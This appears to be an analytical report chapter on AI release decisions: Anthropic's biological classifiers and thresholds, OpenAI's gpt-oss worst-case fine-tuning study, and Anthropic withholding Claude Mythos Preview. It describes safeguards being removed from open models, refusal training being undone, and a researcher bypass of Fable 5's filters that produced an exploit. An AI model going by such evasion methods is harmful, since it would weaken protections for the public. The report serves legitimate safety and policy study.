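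The filters now need much less computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a version that adds about 1% to computing costs. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. With so little added computing and so few refusals, a developer can justify the filters with much weaker evidence of danger than it would have needed a year earlier.

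Anthropic also expected the security standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security, and the share had reached 5.2%. Much of the spending on these staff would make sense for a valuable company anyway, so not all of it should be attributed to the risk of biological weapons.

### Novices in a laboratory

Few published studies had tested whether a model could help people do the physical work, and those had been very small or short. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest such trial so far (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included Opus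 4 and other leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without their safety classifiers.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

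The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made participants less likely to succeed. With so few successes, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

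The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. On cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance of any benefit. This analysis deserves less weight than one registered in advance, but it makes better use of the data than counting nine successes.

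These results support the claim that test scores overstate what a model can do in practice. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Participants who used models found them less helpful as the weeks went on, and both groups rated YouTube above any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice couldn't easily spot these errors. Anthropic's trial measured written plans, so both findings could be correct if models in 2025 helped people much more with planning than with laboratory work.

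But the trial doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to protect Opus 4. It was so small that, at the success rates it found, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also measured the average effect on paid volunteers who worked alone and couldn't study at home, whereas a developer worries about the few people who would work for years and help one another. In other ways the volunteers' job was easier than an attacker's, since they had a ready laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. And Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial began. The later evidence suggests that Opus 4 was probably less dangerous in novices' hands than the planning trial had implied, but at the time it was reasonable to use a modest amount of computing to protect against an error that could have killed many people.

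Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and it is even less informative about the models of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, people have become better at using them, and developers can connect them to specialised biology tools. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, records a virology planning trial in which participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The improvement is again in planning, and only another laboratory trial could show how far it carries over to practical work.

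### Anthropic's biological thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models* gives a definition of CB-1 that is close to the threshold Anthropic couldn't rule out for Opus 4.

In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. In September it gave its mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same classification and protections. At the May 2025 launch, only the flagship had ASL-3 protections, and the smaller Sonnet 4 had ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms with different levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

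The dispute is now about CB-2. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but it now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

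The new wording is more practical because comparing a model with a specialist is easier for testers than deciding what counts as significant help. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the wording considers only one route to a new weapon. He also expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. If developers do that, a rule that counts uncertainty against the company constrains the company much less, since it can change the threshold instead of proving that the model is below it.

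Even the narrower threshold is hard to test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic relied heavily on evaluations run by people to conclude that this model was below CB-2. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the threshold dated from May. Anthropic therefore can't easily repeat the whole assessment for every release.

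## OpenAI releases a model that cannot be recalled: gpt-oss, August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent with precautionary safeguards, but that model ran on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could still change them. It could not recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss or add safeguards to them, so it had to assess the danger before release.

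### What changes when anyone can download a model

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can modify them more freely, and they run on the user's own hardware. The developer can't withdraw them or see what people do with them.

Most safeguards depend on the model running on the developer's servers. Anthropic's classifiers check requests as they pass through its systems, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update by restoring the old version. Neither measure works on a copy that someone runs on their own hardware. A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people can undo that training. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards people have deliberately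 removed.

An open model also stays available while the tools around it improve. Its safety margin at release therefore has to cover every later advance in elicitation, whereas the developer of a closed model can retest it and add safeguards.

The same properties make open models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can repeat an experiment on a model that nobody will retire. Open models can also help defenders. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, during a cyberattack after safeguards on closed frontier models blocked its requests for help.

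### Two postponements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about open weights, in a remark Willison quotes. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. The company planned to release an open model in June 2025 but postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*.

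On 11 July, Altman again postponed the launch, which had been planned for the following week. This time he wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and he set no new date. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reported. Aidan Clark, who helped lead OpenAI's research, wrote "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The second delay lasted about three weeks and probably cost OpenAI little revenue, since it was giving the models away.

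### The worst-case study

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do after modifying it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who understood machine learning and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

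An OpenAI team made versions of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, and trained them further in biology and hacking with the company's best methods. The team left out AI self-improvement because the model was not close to the High capability level in that area.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, it also compared them with those of three open Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The last two came out partway through the testing, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

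| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Similar or slightly better on three, clearly better on one |
| Biology, four tests by SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

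The modified model answered written questions about biology well, but it was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training on that task. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biological material in the original training data, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced. If the reduction had made gpt-oss worse at biology, it might have been a lasting safeguard, because missing knowledge is harder for an attacker to restore than a willingness to answer.

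Extra training improved the model's hacking ability little. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk being noticed. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. A later open model could therefore be much better at hacking just because it is better at long tasks.

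OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish.

### How far below the threshold

The conclusion relied on o3 being below the High threshold, and in biology o3 was close to it. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, so a small mistake in measuring that ability could have changed the result. An earlier version of that test had overstated models' scores, and OpenAI corrected it and reran the models.

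OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-5, which it treated as High that same month without definitive evidence. It could put safeguards around GPT-5, but a High classification for gpt-oss would have required safeguards that an attacker could not remove, which in practice would probably have meant keeping the weights private. The models did differ in ability, but OpenAI also had much more to lose from a precautionary classification of gpt-oss.

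In its outside review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered urgent. But OpenAI wouldn't disclose the internal scores it used to define the High threshold in biology, so outsiders could see that gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold.

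Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited and that better software around the model might bring out more ability. They also assumed an attacker with limited resources. METR noted that the study did not cover the possibility that a biology company could retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the new weights.

### Marginal risk as a method

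A model can be below High and still add to the risk from existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues propose estimating this marginal risk in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
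5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, a model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if an encyclopedia has the same description. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. In their own analysis, they found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because similar tools already existed and defenders could use the new ones too. They found a considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and there was no good way to stop people from using copies of the models already in circulation.

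The method therefore doesn't always favour release. But its conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Someone releasing a far stronger model in 2026 would need to repeat the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that the method leaves out unknown risks and doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

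OpenAI's study concentrated on the fourth step. It compared gpt-oss with its competitors only by test scores, although Wallace and colleagues recognised that a model might also be more dangerous because it was easier to run or made fewer errors. On the other hand, they gave the open competitors no extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was.

### Ten releases that each add 10%

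Suppose ten developers release open models one after another, and each raises the risk of a catastrophe by 10% compared with the models already available. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. An initial risk of 1% a year would have grown to about 2.6%.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
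|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 4th | 10% | 46% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |

A rule that allowed each model to add up to 15% would approve all ten, while one that limited the total increase to 50% would stop the fifth. So the choice of baseline matters more here than the accuracy of each test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers use baselines inconsistently and recommends that they state clearly which one they use.

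OpenAI used a fixed baseline for gpt-oss when applying the High threshold, and one that rises as competitors release stronger models when comparing it with DeepSeek and the others. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any one of them making a clear leap, and recommended considering the total risk as well.

Some companies' rules make this problem worse. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could point to the other's and conclude that its own was not critical.

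### When an equal is already available

One reply is that refusing to release a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally good one. In the example, one developer holding back would reduce the final risk only from 2.59 to 2.36 times the original level, and by less if someone else soon published a similar model. Its honest users would lose the model's benefits in either case.

This argument is good when the models really are equal, because the new one then adds almost nothing. Williams and colleagues discuss the related case of a company that weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's. They say misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

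For gpt-oss, the main doubt about this reply is whether the existing open models were as easy to use. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. A competing model with the same test scores is no substitute for someone working alone if it needs many processors. OpenAI's name may also have attracted people who had never heard of Kimi or Qwen. Even so, the reply was fairly strong in August 2025, because capable open models already existed and gpt-oss was only modestly better.

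The argument that comparable open models were already available would have been much weaker if OpenAI had released its best model openly, since no open model matched it. The relevant question would then have been how soon an equally capable open model would appear. If that took four months, the release would have given attackers the model's abilities about four months early and left defenders that much less time to prepare.

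### How far open models trail closed ones

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's time-horizon data. Epoch AI estimated a gap of four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed frontier models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that open models were about seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks, though the institute had fewer tests of this kind.

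The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared models on a fixed version of a general index and found lags of roughly two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 just 64 days after Fable's release, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary with figures up to 3 December 2026.

It is less clear whether the gap will close. Mozilla calculated that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models' horizons double every four months, as other estimates suggest, catching up would take about 14 years. An earlier Mozilla report found that the gap on general benchmarks had almost disappeared by February 2025 and then widened to 3.3 percentage points, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment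 remains real hurdle*.

Developers need to adjust these figures somewhat before using them to judge a release. Raschka compared open models with closed ones that the public could already use, so the lag behind unreleased models is longer. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, tested them through hosted services. The serving setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 processors, and the best open model that fits on one processor scored 23 points below the leader. A government or a large criminal group could therefore get near-frontier ability without safeguards much sooner than an individual could.

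### What developers now do with their strongest models

By 2026 nearly all of the strongest open models came from China, according to @IT. Jie Tang, co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, which makes GLM, argues that developers should open the most advanced abilities as widely as possible. Other Chinese companies have added conditions to their licences. Moonshot AI gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than Kimi K2, and Alibaba published a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the largest version. These terms may protect revenue, but they won't prevent criminal misuse because criminals will ignore them.

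American companies have mostly kept their best models closed. Meta, once the leading American advocate of open weights, kept Muse Spark closed. Anthropic argues that open models lack adequate safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse. When the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive published an open letter against restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed it a day later, though this didn't commit them to publishing the weights of their own models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed.

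RedMonk found that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than for safety reviews. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common standard for deciding when to open an advanced model, and proposed tiers of access based on rigorous risk assessment. Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability. Developers would then need new ways to prevent harmful retraining, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

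## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss could not complete a simulated attack on a network without hints, even after extra training in hacking. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so much better at hacking that the company would not sell it to the public. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and software maintainers so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model.

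Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, according to a forum thread started by joanv. The restriction therefore applied only to outsiders, though Anthropic did give them a detailed system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that the card was 244 pages long and the company's first for a model it wasn't selling.

### What the model could do

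Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance, and in many cases it also wrote an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into an attack.

Anthropic described flaws that the model had found in three software projects and that maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another flaw was in a line of code in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run that line five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete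 control of the machine.

For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text of a report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company had written that text by April.

DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview also scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and turned 72.4% of identified flaws into working exploits.

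The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided the best evidence from outside the company. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial equipment. The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

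| Model | Published | "The Last Ones" finished | Average steps out of 32 | "Cooling Tower" finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 | no |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 | no |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not stated | no |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as three successes against six would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, is further evidence that it had improved.

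The simulations were easier than many real attacks. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But AISI also limited the computing power for each attempt, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker who could use more might do better.

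### Who got access, and why

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

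Anthropic reasoned that other developers, some perhaps less careful about who used their models, would soon have models with the same skills. Defenders therefore had limited time to fix the flaws such models would find. This is an argument from trajectory, but it rests on an ability Anthropic had already demonstrated, whereas OpenAI had not demonstrated the misuse it feared from GPT-2.

Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview, but it wanted to sell models of the same class eventually. It planned to first test new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. This order was sensible because a flaw in the safeguards would do less damage with a weaker model.

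### OpenAI releases GPT-5.5

On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In AISI's tests it finished "The Last Ones" as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

Withholding a model prevents less harm once a rival releases a comparable one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that public access to Mythos Preview would let criminals do an extra $100 million of damage a week. Withholding it prevents all of that damage as long as no other company sells a comparable model. If GPT-5.5 then enables $70 million of the same damage, withholding Mythos Preview prevents only $30 million a week. Withholding it probably also costs Anthropic more than before, since customers can now buy from OpenAI instead.

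How far the value fell is uncertain. AISI measured what GPT-5.5 could do under test conditions, and OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped ordinary customers from using much of that ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also probably stronger than GPT-5.5. Even so, Anthropic's chosen defenders had sole access to a model of this kind only briefly. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so they had perhaps a two-month head start on the public.

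Anthropic had also held back an early version of its first Claude model in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, to avoid starting a race. It felt free to launch once OpenAI had released ChatGPT. According to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained a few months from the delay and that Anthropic lost its chance to lead the consumer market.

Open-weights models set a later and firmer deadline. AISI found that they lag by four to seven months in hacking. If that lag holds, an open-weights model that matches Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, counting from April.

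### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software, according to the update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version using Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release.

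Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported these figures for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
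| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

(Some of the 530 reports went straight to maintainers who had asked to see findings before anyone checked them.)

Finding flaws had become easy, but someone still had to reproduce each one, judge how serious it was, write to the maintainers and design a patch. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also noted that it was still early in the usual 90-day repair period and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it.

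Three months later, the number of recorded fixes was still low. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings of every severity, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed. Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic's records.

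Garrity's headline figure, that 0.8% of the 26,153 findings had been fixed, makes the project look worse than it was. Most of those findings were a model's unchecked suggestions, which no maintainer had seen. By the ledger's count, maintainers had fixed about 9% of the 2,298 flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, which is still a low rate after five months. But the ledger doesn't cover repairs that partners made to their own products, and Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws than the ledger listed.

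The delay therefore helped large companies with their own security teams far more than volunteer projects. Amodei later said that many firms used the time to strengthen their systems, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nobody can count the attacks this prevented. But a flaw in a browser affects everyone who uses it, so even a few hundred repairs in widely used programs could have been very valuable.

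### What Anthropic gave up

On 21 October, Amodei answered critics who accused Anthropic of caring only about winning the race. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that the company had held Mythos back for four months, from February, when the model was ready, to June, when the public could use a model of its class. In a post quoted by the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

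Four months is probably too high an estimate of how far the decision itself set Anthropic back. Anthropic would have spent part of the time before 7 April on testing anyway, and only nine weeks passed between the announcement and the public release. The company also kept using the model for its own work. It lost sales and market position, and GPT-5.5 increased that loss by giving customers an alternative. The estimate also comes from a chief executive defending his record. But some setback is believable, because a company with the strongest model on the market can charge more for it.

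### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, argued that Mythos Preview was close to the trend set by earlier models. METR's data on general software work partly supports this. AISI calculated from that data that time horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months with Mythos Preview excluded and every 4.0 months with it included. In hacking, however, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend AISI had estimated in February, which had the 80% time horizon doubling every 4.7 months. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time.

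Marcus may therefore be right about general ability and wrong about hacking. Either way, the trend isn't enough to decide whether Anthropic should have released the model, since steady progress can still take a model past a dangerous level. If a model is on trend, rivals will probably match it soon, which makes a delay less valuable and preparation more urgent.

Another objection is that weaker models could find the same flaws. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the press had spread the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which was "just not true". UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* cited AISI's short exercises, in which Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the "apprentice" tasks and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well. Anthropic itself said that models already on sale could find large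 numbers of flaws, and customers had used one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 in three weeks.

The gap was much wider on long attacks, where the model has to find a flaw, exploit it and then build on what it has gained. Opus 4.6 got halfway through AISI's simulated network on average and never finished. The Firefox comparison also suggests a large difference in searching for flaws, although Mozilla examined different versions of the browser and may have looked harder the second time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, liked another writer's comparison of Opus to a butter knife and Mythos to a steak knife, in which you could do the whole job with the butter knife but won't. For a criminal, the saving in effort may decide whether an attack is worth trying. The objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but a weak one to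 the claim that it made attacks easier.

The most common criticism was that the announcement was marketing, since telling the world that a product is too dangerous to sell is a good way to advertise it. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, wrote that Anthropic had played the media "like a fiddle", and noted that Amodei and Jack Clark had also co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. Schneier called Project Glasswing a fantastic PR move and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Tech Trenches lists warnings from Anthropic that came close to product launches or fundraising, but admits it can't prove the timing was deliberate. The blog also claims that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, which, if true, weakens the case for limited access as a protection.

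Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, replied that a bluff would have failed quickly, because Anthropic had shown real flaws in public and some of the world's largest technology companies were using the model. The partners had reason to be polite about the model, since they were getting free use of something their competitors couldn't buy. AISI's results and the published patches are better evidence against a bluff. The timing is weak evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic released new models so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have fallen near a launch.

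Anthropic almost certainly gained attention and customers from the announcement, but its warning was still true, because the model could hack unusually well. Schneier's complaint about secrecy was stronger. Anthropic had to withhold most details in April because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but that reason applies to fewer flaws as maintainers release patches. Anthropic was at fault for the mismatched totals that Garrity found months later.

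### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strict safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before Anthropic released Fable 5, no safeguards had been good enough. On 22 May, 18 days before the release, Anthropic was still saying that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the company now had more confidence in its guardrails. Marcus thought it had just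 tacked some on and released the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that in the month before Fable 5's launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request about hacking or dangerous biology, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who slipped slightly past them would usually still get nothing dangerous. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Internal and external testers, including AISI and the US government, spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

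These measures inconvenienced honest users, and many complained that the filters were too broad. But they let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities without waiting for the world's software to become safe, which would have taken years at the rate open-source developers were fixing flaws.

### The suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

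A report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, prompted the government's order. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters, got the model to identify several flaws, and obtained code showing how to exploit one of them. The order banned only foreigners from using the model, but Anthropic had no nationality checks, so it shut the model down for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that "Dario refused", according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that recalling models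 over such a bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

Anthropic then tested other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weights Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic was making much the same argument that its critics had made about Mythos Preview in April. The argument was better supported in June, because it concerned a few known flaws that Anthropic could test each model on. But Anthropic still hadn't shown whether the same bypass could unlock something worse, which a cautious official would have wanted to know.

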